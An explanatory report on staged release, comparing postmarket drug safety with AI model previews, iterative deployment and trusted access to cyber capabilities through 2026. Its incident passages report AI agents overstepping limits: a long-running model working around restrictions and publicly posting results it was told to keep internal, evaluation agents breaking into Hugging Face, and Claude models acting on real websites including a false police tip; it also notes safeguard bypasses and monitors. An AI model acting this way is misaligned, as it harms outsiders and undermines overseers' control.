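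Even with careful trials, many drug risks come to light only after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) later had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most serious kind on an American drug label) or a public safety notice. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

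Only three drugs were withdrawn, and they illustrate the difference between a new kind of harm and a rise in a common one. According to Drug Discovery Trends' *One in Three Drugs Found to Pose Safety Risks Post FDA Approval*, the arthritis drug Bextra and the bowel drug Zelnorm carried cardiovascular risks. Because heart disease is common, showing that a drug causes more of it requires a large comparison. Raptiva, a psoriasis drug, increased the risk of a fatal brain infection so rare that a handful of cases would stand out, but a trial of a few thousand people may well contain none.

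Haste seems to affect safety, but not consistently. Safety events were about twice as frequent among drugs with accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early signs of benefit, and among drugs it approved close to its deadline. But they were less than half as frequent among drugs it reviewed in under 200 days. Perhaps regulators decide the clearest cases quickly and take until the deadline to decide the doubtful ones.

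Later studies report higher figures, mostly because they count milder events:

- Fan, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs*, found a safety-related label change for 69 percent of 214 American drugs for rare diseases, but a severe one, such as a boxed warning, for only 14.5 percent.
- Mooghali, Wallach and colleagues (2026), in *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval*, also arrived at 69 percent, for 52 cancer drugs, with a median of 2.2 years to the first action. Most of the actions were ordinary new warnings. Six of the drugs gained a boxed warning and two left the market for safety reasons.

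Not all of these events are failures of the trials, since regulators approve drugs knowing that they will learn more from wider use. In Europe, Picato was the only one of the 498 medicines that left the market for safety reasons, and Bouwman and colleagues conclude that the plans for monitoring drugs after approval have been adequate. Few withdrawals could also mean that few harms have been noticed. Among the American cancer drugs, 12 of the 13 whose required follow-up studies included safety analyses later had a safety action, compared with 24 of the other 39. Mooghali and colleagues suggest that active searching helps to find harm, although the FDA may have asked for those analyses for drugs it already had doubts about.

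## How are AI models released in stages, and what are the stages for?

AI companies began releasing their models in stages largely by choice, unlike drug companies, which the law requires to test medicines in stages. AI companies also mostly decide for themselves who gets access at each stage and what would make them stop. OpenAI did much to set the pattern between 2019 and 2022 with GPT-2, GPT-3 and DALL-E 2.

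### GPT-2: four sizes in nine months

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. It declined to publish the full model for fear that people would use it to produce disinformation, and released a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Versions with 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters followed in May, August and November. OpenAI may not have planned these stages from the start, since it adopted the term "staged release" only in May, according to MIT Technology Review.

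Unlike Chrome's stages, these enlarged the model rather than the group of users, because anyone could download each version as soon as it came out. OpenAI couldn't roll back a release, because it couldn't recall copies that people had already downloaded. The method therefore depended on getting some warning from small models of what larger ones would do.

OpenAI's report on the release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), explains that the pauses gave researchers time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. Four outside institutions examined the full model before its release. Cornell University studied how readily people believed its writing, and the University of Oregon looked for bias. The University of Texas at Austin tested whether software could still recognise GPT-2's writing after someone had trained the model further. The Middlebury Institute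 of International Studies studied how extremists could use it.

The Cornell researchers found that 72 percent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83 percent for real New York Times articles, though a person had picked out some of the samples. They also had people rate the credibility of text from three sizes of the model on a scale up to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the next size 6.72 and the largest 6.91. The small difference between the last two made OpenAI more inclined to release the largest. The Middlebury team showed that further training could make GPT-2 produce propaganda for any of four ideologies.

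OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the largest model's text about 95 percent of the time. OpenAI had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate. Suppose one article in a hundred is machine-written, and the detector misclassifies 5 percent of each kind. Out of 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 machine-written ones but also flag 495 that people wrote, so more than five in six flagged articles would be the work of people.

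By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip maker Nvidia had trained a model more than five times as large. Others had published larger models by November. OpenAI still completed its staged release, to give the field a test case of the whole process. By then the delay was probably keeping the technology from very few people who were determined to get it.

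Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described academics who study language processing as reacting largely negatively to OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model, with some claiming that its only reason was to generate media hype. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision against an open letter calling for full release, arguing that access to AI is not good in itself and that its uses matter more as it becomes more powerful.

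Withholding a model attracts publicity whatever the motive, so the headlines are weak evidence either way. OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse by November, but that is also hard to interpret. The fears may have been exaggerated, the delay may have helped, or people may have misused the model without OpenAI noticing. Jack Clark worked on the release and later co-founded Anthropic. In a passage that Willison quotes, Clark has since written that people who imagine future risks can't tell when those risks will arrive, on what scale or how severely, which is a big problem if they use them to justify policy now.

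### The waitlists for GPT-3 and DALL-E 2

OpenAI kept its next language model, GPT-3, on its own servers. From June 2020, developers could apply to use it through an API, an interface that lets one company's software send requests to another's. OpenAI had to approve each application built on GPT-3 before it went live.

OpenAI gave three reasons for not publishing the model. Selling access would pay for its research, few others could afford to run such a large model, and it could cut off anyone who misused the API. The third reason matters most for staging, because OpenAI could now admit users gradually and remove them, which it couldn't do with GPT-2. It ended the waitlist in November 2021, when tens of thousands of developers were using its models. OpenAI (2021) said that progress with safeguards, including a free content filter, had made this possible.

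The most useful lesson was that OpenAI had prepared for the wrong kinds of misuse. It had concentrated on political disinformation, the main worry about GPT-2, and had limited the length of GPT-3's answers because propagandists used to write long articles by hand. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a trial with a few customers showed that length limits did little to reduce violations of its rules. The company stopped hundreds of people and groups from misusing GPT-3, many of them for purposes it hadn't anticipated or hadn't expected to be common, such as advertising dubious medical products and acting out racist fantasies. Standard tests of language models didn't cover much of what OpenAI was seeing, so it wrote new ones.

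OpenAI gave about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users access to DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions, in spring 2022. In May, it began admitting up to 1,000 people a week from a waitlist. In July, it started inviting a million more and selling credits for extra pictures, as OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) announced. It ended the waitlist in September, when 1.5 million people were making more than two million pictures a day.

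The first users of DALL·E 2 made three million pictures in about six weeks. Jang (2022) reported in *DALL·E 2 research preview update* that OpenAI's systems flagged fewer than 0.05 percent of the pictures users downloaded or shared, and that reviewers confirmed about 30 percent of the flags. That is at most one confirmed violation in about 6,700 pictures. The rate was reassuringly low, but at two million pictures a day it could still mean up to 300 violations daily, not counting any the systems missed.

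During the preview, early users reported biased pictures, which helped OpenAI develop and test a way of making pictures of people more diverse when the request didn't specify race or gender. In the company's own evaluation, users were 12 times more likely after this change to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds. OpenAI also began rejecting uploaded photographs with realistic faces and improved its filters. A preview was well suited to finding these problems because they were common and anyone could see them in the pictures.

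### ChatGPT opens to everyone

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, free of charge and without a waitlist. It called the launch the latest step in its "iterative deployment", informed by what it had learned from earlier models. It also called ChatGPT a research preview, although users needed no invitation or vetting.

Few people at the company expected ChatGPT to draw a large audience. In a press account that Willison (2023) quotes, employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. Many employees who weren't directly involved, including some who worked on safety, hadn't realised it had launched. In an interview that Willison also quotes, John Schulman, who helped build ChatGPT, said he had expected it to gain a following but not mainstream popularity.

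OpenAI let the public determine the size of the launch, even if it thought of the launch as a small first stage. GPT-2, a far weaker model, had taken nine months to reach full release.

### From closed to open

Irene Solaiman, the lead author of OpenAI's report on GPT-2, later wrote what has become a standard classification of release methods, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). It has six levels, from fully closed to fully open:

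| Level | What outsiders get | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | No access | The first DALL-E |
| Gradual or staged | More of the system over time | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | A website or app where they can use the model | DALL-E 2 |
| API | A connection to the model for their own software | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | The model's parameters, also called weights | Stable Diffusion |
| Fully open | The weights, the code and the training data | BLOOM |

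Unlike the other levels, the second describes how a model is released over time rather than the kind of access people end up with. DALL-E 2, for example, was a hosted model throughout, but users got access in stages. Solaiman notes that the stages have no standard length, and that substantial research into a model's effects on society takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

The largest step on this scale is from API access to downloadable weights, because the developer can then no longer withdraw the model or control its use. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on its own servers before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days. The official release came in August 2022, with a filter against sexual images that anyone who downloaded the model could switch off. People soon used versions of the model to make sexual images of real people without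 their consent. Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Video Deepfake Abuse*, know of no evidence that anyone did this successfully on a large scale with OpenAI's DALL-E 2, even though researchers found ways past its safeguards. The staged release explains only part of the difference, because OpenAI had also filtered the training data and could keep updating its filters and suspending users.

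### Today's usual order

A typical frontier model, one of the most capable at the time of its release, now goes through most of these stages:

| Stage | Who has access | What the developer can learn | Other purposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Employees | How the model behaves in long, real tasks | Speeding up the company's own work |
| Outside testing | Hired experts, research groups, government institutes | Whether it has dangerous abilities and whether its safeguards hold | Reassuring customers and governments |
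| Limited preview | Invited, vetted or waitlisted users | Faults and misuse in ordinary work | Giving others time to prepare, publicity, rationing |
| Paid tiers | Subscribers and business customers | A wider range of uses | Revenue, rationing |
| All users | Anyone eligible, often including free users | Rare faults and the habits of a broad public | Market share |
| Open weights, sometimes | Anyone who downloads the model | Little, because it cannot see how people use their copies | Outside research, use in other companies' products |

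Companies often skip or combine stages. Most frontier models never reach the last one, while some developers, including China's DeepSeek, have published a new model's weights on launch day.

The event that ends a stage is a good clue to its purpose. If a company is trying to learn, it should widen access once it has answered its questions and fixed the problems it found. If it is rationing computing power, it will widen access when new chips arrive. When OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it in ChatGPT at first, and Sam Altman said the company had run out of chips. A preview that gives others time to prepare should end when they are ready, for example, once software makers have fixed the flaws that the model can find. Some companies keep part of the restriction permanently through trusted access, which limits a capability to vetted users.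 A stage that exists mainly for publicity can end whenever the company wants more customers.

A single stage can serve several of these purposes, but each purpose calls for different users. Learning requires a random sample, publicity requires people whose work others will admire, and preparation requires the people who would have to repair the damage. The 200 artists and researchers who first tried DALL-E 2 were well suited to showing what it could do, but they were unlikely to reveal how teenagers would use it.

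The company also chooses its outside testers, who may worry about losing access if they publish something unflattering. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report, proposed a neutral "staged release board" to decide who gets early access. Such a board would protect testers who criticize the company and probably bring in a wider variety of testers, though a company in a hurry would have little reason to submit to one voluntarily.

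### OpenAI's case for iterative deployment

Iterative deployment is OpenAI's name for releasing successive systems early so that the company and society learn from each. It can be combined with a staged rollout but doesn't require one, as ChatGPT's launch showed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company used to expect AI to reach human-level ability in a sudden leap, but now expects a series of systems, each somewhat more useful than the last. If so, releasing each system early lets people learn how to make the next one safe by using the current one, and lets society adjust gradually.

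Good evidence supports the claim about learning. OpenAI rewrote its tests after GPT-3 and its filters after DALL-E 2, and a more recent case is stronger evidence. In 2026, OpenAI gave some employees access to a model that could work on its own for very long periods, and the model behaved in ways the company's tests had missed. It sometimes worked around restrictions that would have made earlier models give up. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better and built a monitor that follows a whole task instead of judging each action separately. When OpenAI reran a small set of the situations that had gone wrong, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor.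 It then restored limited access.

Discoveries of this kind are hard to replace with planning. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that methods for anticipating misuse are still immature. But these examples show the value of real use more than of stages, since a wider release of DALL-E 2 would have revealed its biases sooner. A small stage limits the harm from a fault only if the company pauses the rollout to fix it.

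Companies have learned much less from staged releases about gradual effects on society. After nearly two years of GPT-3, OpenAI could describe people who wrote advertising copy faster and some who lost work, but it admitted that it did not understand the net effect on jobs well. Its attempts to measure social impact had often "raised more questions than answers".

Lessons from one model may also not apply to the next. Robert Trager, who co-directs a research centre on AI governance at Oxford, argues that iterative deployment works best when releases are frequent and the changes between them are minor, as Nolan (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Trager doubts that OpenAI's systems will always differ so little. The long-running model supports this doubt, since its persistence made older tests inadequate. OpenAI acknowledges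 that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

### Has society had time to adapt?

The evidence on adaptation is weaker. GPT-2's slow release influenced AI researchers, and at least two other groups adopted similar staged releases that year. Developers then had access to GPT-3 for more than two years before ChatGPT appeared. Schools had little reason to prepare during that time, because few pupils had used GPT-3. New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT within weeks of its launch and lifted the block a few months later.

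In September 2026, nearly four years after the launch, the two largest school districts in the United States announced new bans on student use of generative AI. New York's covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students, as Education Week reported that month in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*

A ban can be a form of adaptation, and New York's is narrower than its first, which suggests that the city has learned something. Defenders of iterative deployment can also fairly say that schools would be worse prepared if they were meeting chatbots for the first time in 2026. But large institutions are still changing their minds about basic questions while the technology keeps changing. A teacher who has learned to recognise chatbot essays is little better protected against an agent that can complete a whole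 online course. Early release gives schools experience of AI sooner, but it doesn't delay the next model to give them time to use what they have learned.

Other critics object to the method itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that warns about dangers from AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts can expose the world to harmful behaviour before anyone has fully dealt with it. He called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The psychologist Gary Marcus called it an excuse to release systems without proper testing in isolation.

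Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, defends gradual release but thinks OpenAI's essay misrepresents the company's history. The essay attributes OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 to the old belief in a sudden leap. Brundage, who took part in the decision, replies that this belief had nothing to do with it, and that releasing GPT-2 in steps and sharing the lessons was iterative deployment, even if it wasn't called that. He fears that the new account will make people demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before they slow a release. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, similarly worries that people will remember only that OpenAI looked silly in 2019, without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake. Companies will find it hard to be cautious again if they are ridiculed whenever nothing goes wrong.

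### Harm before the first public stage

All these plans measure exposure by the number of users, which made sense when a model could only answer the person using it. An agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, can affect other people even before it has any customers.

OpenAI had told its long-running model to share some results only internally, but the model got past its restrictions and posted them on a public website. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post but could not undo the disclosure, because other people had already seen the results and used them in their own work. Nobody seems to have been hurt.

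A more serious case came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident that August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any stage of a rollout. OpenAI was running a test in isolation, which should have been the safest step.

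In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies, during evaluations and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes the impact as minimal. One of the models involved, Claude Haiku 4.5, was already on sale when it submitted a false tip to a police website, so some of these incidents are better evidence of how the company ran its tests than of how unreleased models behave.

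For agents, the first stage begins when a developer connects a model to systems that other people use. Anthropic responded by suspending live internet access in all its internal evaluations. This protects outsiders, but it also makes the tests less like how customers will use the model, so more of its faults may go unnoticed until the preview.

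## How long do limited previews of frontier AI models last, and are they getting shorter?

Limited previews of frontier AI models are much shorter than they were before 2025, but the decline hasn't been steady. In 2019 OpenAI took nearly nine months to release all of GPT-2. In September 2026 it took one day to extend GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, from a few selected organisations to paying customers. By late 2025 OpenAI was releasing major models with no preview, but in 2026 three companies brought previews back for models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting security flaws.

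### Counting the days

The length of a preview depends on which dates one picks. In the table, a preview starts when a company announces that selected outsiders can use a model. It ends at general availability, when any member of the public in a country where the product is on sale can get the model by signing up and, if necessary, paying. Free users may still have to wait. If the public gets a different version from the preview users, the preview ends when the public version becomes available. These definitions apply regardless of the companies' own labels, such as "preview".

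| Model | First limited access | General availability | Days between | Who had access then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | 5 November 2019 | 264 | Anyone, free |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | 18 November 2021 | 525 | Developers, paying after a free trial |
| DALL-E 2 | 6 April 2022 | 28 September 2022 | 175 | Anyone, with some free pictures each month |
| ChatGPT | None | 30 November 2022 | 0 | Anyone, free |
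| Bing chatbot (Microsoft) | 7 February 2023 | 4 May 2023 | 86 | Anyone, free |
| Sora (OpenAI's video generator) | 15 February 2024 | 9 December 2024 | 298 | Subscribers |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 12 November 2025 | 0 | Subscribers, then free users |
| GPT-5.2 | None | 11 December 2025 | 0 | Subscribers and developers |
| Claude Mythos Preview, followed by Claude Fable 5 | April 2026 | 9 June 2026 | 40 to 69 | Subscribers and developers |
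| GPT-5.6 | 26 June 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 13 | The public, including free users by September |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | 4 September 2026 | 1 | Some subscribers |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 30 September 2026 | 13 October 2026 | 13 | Subscribers and developers |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | None | 9 November 2026 | 0 | All users, as Anthropic describes it |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | None so far | – | Vetted organisations |
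| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | None | 17 November 2026 | 0 | Subscribers and developers |

GPT-2 fits the rule only loosely, because anyone could download its smallest version from the first day. The Mythos figure is a range because *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI* (Torres, 2026) gives only the month of the first restricted release. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 three days after its release to comply with US export controls and restored it on 1 July, according to a notice that Willison (2026) reproduces.

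Astra's limited preview lasted one day for business customers and Pro subscribers, about four days for Plus subscribers and indefinitely for free users. On 3 September, only organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, which focuses on cybersecurity, could use it. Business customers and Pro subscribers, who pay at least $100 a month, began to get it the next day, as Hall (2026) reported in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Plus subscribers, who pay $20, were getting it by about 7 September, though not in ordinary chats, according to Jordan News' *Astra Arrives on ChatGPT Plus* (2026). Free users still had older models, and OpenAI had not said whether they would ever get Astra, it-daily reported.

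### Is there a trend?

Nine of these models had a preview that ended. The previews of the five models from before 2025 lasted between 86 and 525 days, with a median of 264. Those of the four models from 2026 lasted between 1 and 69 days, with a median of 13. Randomly assigning the nine lengths to the nine models would give the 2026 models the four shortest only once in 126 times. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the difference, but this calculation treats the models as a fair sample, and they are a list of famous launches.

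Averages based on famous launches could be too high or too low. Companies release many lesser-known models, often with no preview, so a full list would include more previews of zero days. But some long previews are hard to date. Google was still testing Gemini 3.5 Pro with partners in late July 2026, after missing a planned June launch, according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). That preview may well have lasted longer than GPT-5.6's. The averages also leave out previews that never end, such as Mythos 5.2's, which makes previews look shorter than they are.

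Whether previews are getting shorter also depends on the starting point. A 13-day preview is very short compared with GPT-3's, but it is an increase from GPT-5.2. TestingCatalog (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 went to all API developers and began reaching paid plans on launch day.

All four models with completed previews in 2026 had strong cyber capabilities. Anthropic initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). OpenAI called GPT-5.6 Sol its most capable model yet for cybersecurity. It then rated Astra its first model to reach the "critical" level, meaning that Astra might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step help. Google gave Argon to security teams first. OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the US government's request.

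In November, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 went straight to paying customers. Companies may now preview only the first model at a new level of danger and release its updates directly, while limiting the riskiest abilities to vetted users. Two launches are not much evidence of this, though.

### What else could explain the shorter previews

Companies also limit access when they are short of chips, so a long preview isn't always a sign of caution. The version of Sora that subscribers got in December 2024 was new and much faster, and OpenAI presumably spent part of the ten-month wait making it cheap enough to run. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a preview for trusted partners and, separately, a restriction on an extra-fast version until the company had more capacity. Cheaper models and more chips could therefore explain some of the shortening of previews.

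Companies now also ration access after a model goes on sale. Notebookcheck reports that Pro subscribers could send Astra only 50 or 200 messages a week in ordinary chats, depending on their plan. Such caps reduce exposure, so Astra's launch was somewhat more gradual than a one-day preview suggests.

Companies' labels don't reliably show when a limited preview ends. Microsoft kept calling the Bing chatbot a preview until December 2023, and by that label its preview lasted 297 days instead of 86. Digital Matters' *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) points out that OpenAI's help pages described GPT-6.2 as "in preview" although every Plus and Pro subscriber could use it. GitHub (2026), which offers Astra in its Copilot coding assistant, called the model "generally available" a day after the limited launch but warned customers that the rollout would be gradual.

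OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in stages divided by function. It first offered the models in Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for long tasks and programming. About a week later, it began bringing a version of Sol, the cheaper model, to the main chat window, according to Levytam (2026) in *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab*. In Enterprise and Edu accounts, which serve businesses and universities, both models stayed off until an owner enabled them.

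The public often gets something different from what preview users had. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model, but that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. If a preview ended only when anyone could use a Mythos model, the one that began in April would still have been running in November, more than six months later. The table lists that preview as lasting 40 to 69 days because Fable 5 counts as the public version.

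Finally, a lot of testing happens before a preview or launch. OpenAI's employees used Astra for weeks before its launch, which the company had already delayed to add safety tests, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Thousands of Google's employees were using Argon when its preview began, as Riley (2026) reported in *Google's new frontier AI model Gemini 4 Argon goes to cybersecurity defenders*. They far outnumbered the 200 people who first tried DALL-E 2, though neither group was typical of the public.

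The dates indicate that outsiders now get less time with a well-known new model before it goes on sale than they did between 2019 and 2024. They don't show that companies test their models less overall, or that previews will keep getting shorter.

### Previews and the life of a model

Models also replace one another much faster than they used to. One can therefore compare a preview with the time a model spends as the newest of its line:

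preview's share = days of preview / days from first limited access to the successor's release

| Model | Days of preview | Successor | Days until the successor | Preview's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 525 | GPT-4 | 1,006 | 52% |
| DALL-E 2 | 175 | DALL-E 3 | About 550 | 32% |
| GPT-5.6 | 13 | GPT-6 Astra | 69 | 19% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 75 | 1% |

The first row overstates GPT-3's lifespan, because OpenAI released improved versions before GPT-4. Even so, GPT-5.6's preview looks less short when measured as a share of the model's time as the newest. It was one-thirteenth as long as DALL-E 2's, but its share was only about 40 percent lower. Some of the shortening reflects a faster product cycle. Astra's preview was short by either measure.

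Other companies move just as fast. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and had replaced it twice by 9 November. Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash three weeks after its previous language model (SiliconANGLE, *Google launches two Gemini 3.8 models with cutting-edge reasoning capabilities*, 2026).

If GPT-5.6 caused a harm that takes six months to notice, the first preview users would notice it in late December 2026, after OpenAI had launched Astra and GPT-6.2. The discovery would still be useful if the newer models had the same fault, or if people were still using GPT-5.6, as free ChatGPT users were in September. But researchers would need time to check the newer models, and by then OpenAI might be preparing another.

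Long previews are also less practical when companies replace models quickly. A 90-day preview of Astra would have ended on 2 December, 15 days after OpenAI released its successor. By then, most customers would have had little reason to want Astra. A company that wanted 90 days of evidence about each model would have to release models less often or let previews overlap.

### What a company can learn in the time available

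OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for 13 days to learn whether its safeguards prevented misuse and whether they got in the way of legitimate work. Thirteen days is a reasonable time to learn the second, because a security engineer whose harmless request is refused notices at once and can complain the same day. Sam Altman said the company made "many changes" during its talks with the government (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval*).

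OpenAI could learn little about misuse from the preview because it had picked partners it trusted. It relied instead on hired testers and on automated attacks, which used more than 700,000 GPU hours.

Google's preview of Argon also lasted 13 days but had a different aim. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives governments, hospitals, telecoms companies and other defenders early access so that they can strengthen their systems before new threats arrive. More than 650 organisations had joined by the end of September. Thirteen days was enough for them to find flaws and start fixing them, but probably not to finish. Google's Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in software, normally gives the makers 90 days to fix one before it publishes the details.

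Defenders kept an advantage after the 13-day preview, because Fairwind members can use Argon without its cyber guardrails. The version Riley describes in *Gemini 4 Argon reaches Gemini app Pro and Ultra subscribers* keeps them. This makes the short preview less worrying for security, but also less informative about the public version. People working without the guardrails can't discover how often the guardrails block an ordinary programmer or how easily an attacker gets around them.

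Astra's one-day preview was long enough to reveal crashes and overloaded servers. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that the limited stage was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities, which they could hardly do in a day. An attacker may need far less time. In one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already public Windows flaw, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). After the first day, OpenAI's main protection was restricting Astra's strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. The company probably learned more from its weeks of internal use than from the preview.

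A preview is also less informative if the company keeps changing the model. Some people who used GPT-6.2 before its launch complained that it got stuck in unproductive loops, abandoned tasks too early and wrote confusing summaries, but they also praised it for finding problems that other models had missed. OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the last three to four days and that some reviewers had missed them (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). If so, some reviews described a model that customers never received, and nobody outside OpenAI had used the final version for more than about four days.

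## What is gained by holding back one dangerous capability?

A company can release a model to everyone but reserve one dangerous function, such as finding and exploiting security flaws, for people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI relied on this kind of trusted access in 2026, which partly explains how they could sell such capable models after short previews or none. The public gets most of the model at once, while the dangerous function spreads slowly enough to give other people time to prepare for it.

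### How developers restrict one function

Developers train the model to refuse certain requests. They also run classifiers, separate AI systems that look for signs of misuse and can stop an answer. When a classifier stops an answer from Anthropic's Fable 5, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user gets a notice. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation, which means training another model on Fable's answers. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, because some attacks are visible only across many requests.

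The company then lifts some of these safeguards for customers it has vetted. Through its Daybreak programme, OpenAI checks customers' identities, monitors their use and requires them to attest that their work is legitimate. Conversely, Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts the company has flagged as high-risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).

Daybreak has two tiers. Blue is for ordinary defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software, and Red is for people whose job includes writing attacks to test a system. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login, that its models completed:

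| Model and type of access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue removes the classifiers, but that makes almost no difference on these requests because the model's training still leads it to refuse. OpenAI had to train a separate model to answer them.

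Vetting users works only if unvetted people can't use the model. A 2026 blog post, *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, reports that a group on the chat service Discord reached Anthropic's restricted model by guessing its web address and using a contractor's access.

### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar. In June, Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare.

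Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software within about a month. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined.

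Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which often depend on volunteers. The work slowed down badly after the scan, because a person has to reproduce each flaw, check how serious it is and write a report, and the project's maintainers then have to fix it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws, and maintainers had fixed 75 of them. Anthropic said the number was low because most reports were recent, its count had probably missed some fixes, and the maintainers were overloaded. Some maintainers had asked it to send reports more slowly.

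The figures for flaws of every severity are worse. The May figures come from Anthropic and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. The late-summer figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) by Garrity, who works for a security company and compared Anthropic's claims with its public ledger.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | After nearly five months |
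|---|---|---|
| Found by the model | 23,019 | 26,153 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | About 2,550 |
| Fixed | 97 | 202 in the ledger, 421 on Anthropic's dashboard |

If the ledger is roughly complete, Anthropic was reporting about 70 flaws a week, and at that rate it would need more than six years to report the rest. Many of those may not matter. In the first 1,752 checks of candidates that the model rated as serious, experts found that 91 percent were real flaws but only 62 percent were serious. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5 percent as serious, and the maintainers only 51.3 percent.

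Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic public-relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and complained that Anthropic asks people to trust data it won't release. The evidence is against his claim about Mythos. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks. His complaint about the data is fair. Anthropic has a reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but this doesn't explain why its own totals for fixes differ, at 202 and 421.

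### One model under two names

In June, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Everyone could use Fable 5, which has the safeguards described above, while Glasswing partners got Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, as Anthropic explained at the launch of version 5.2.

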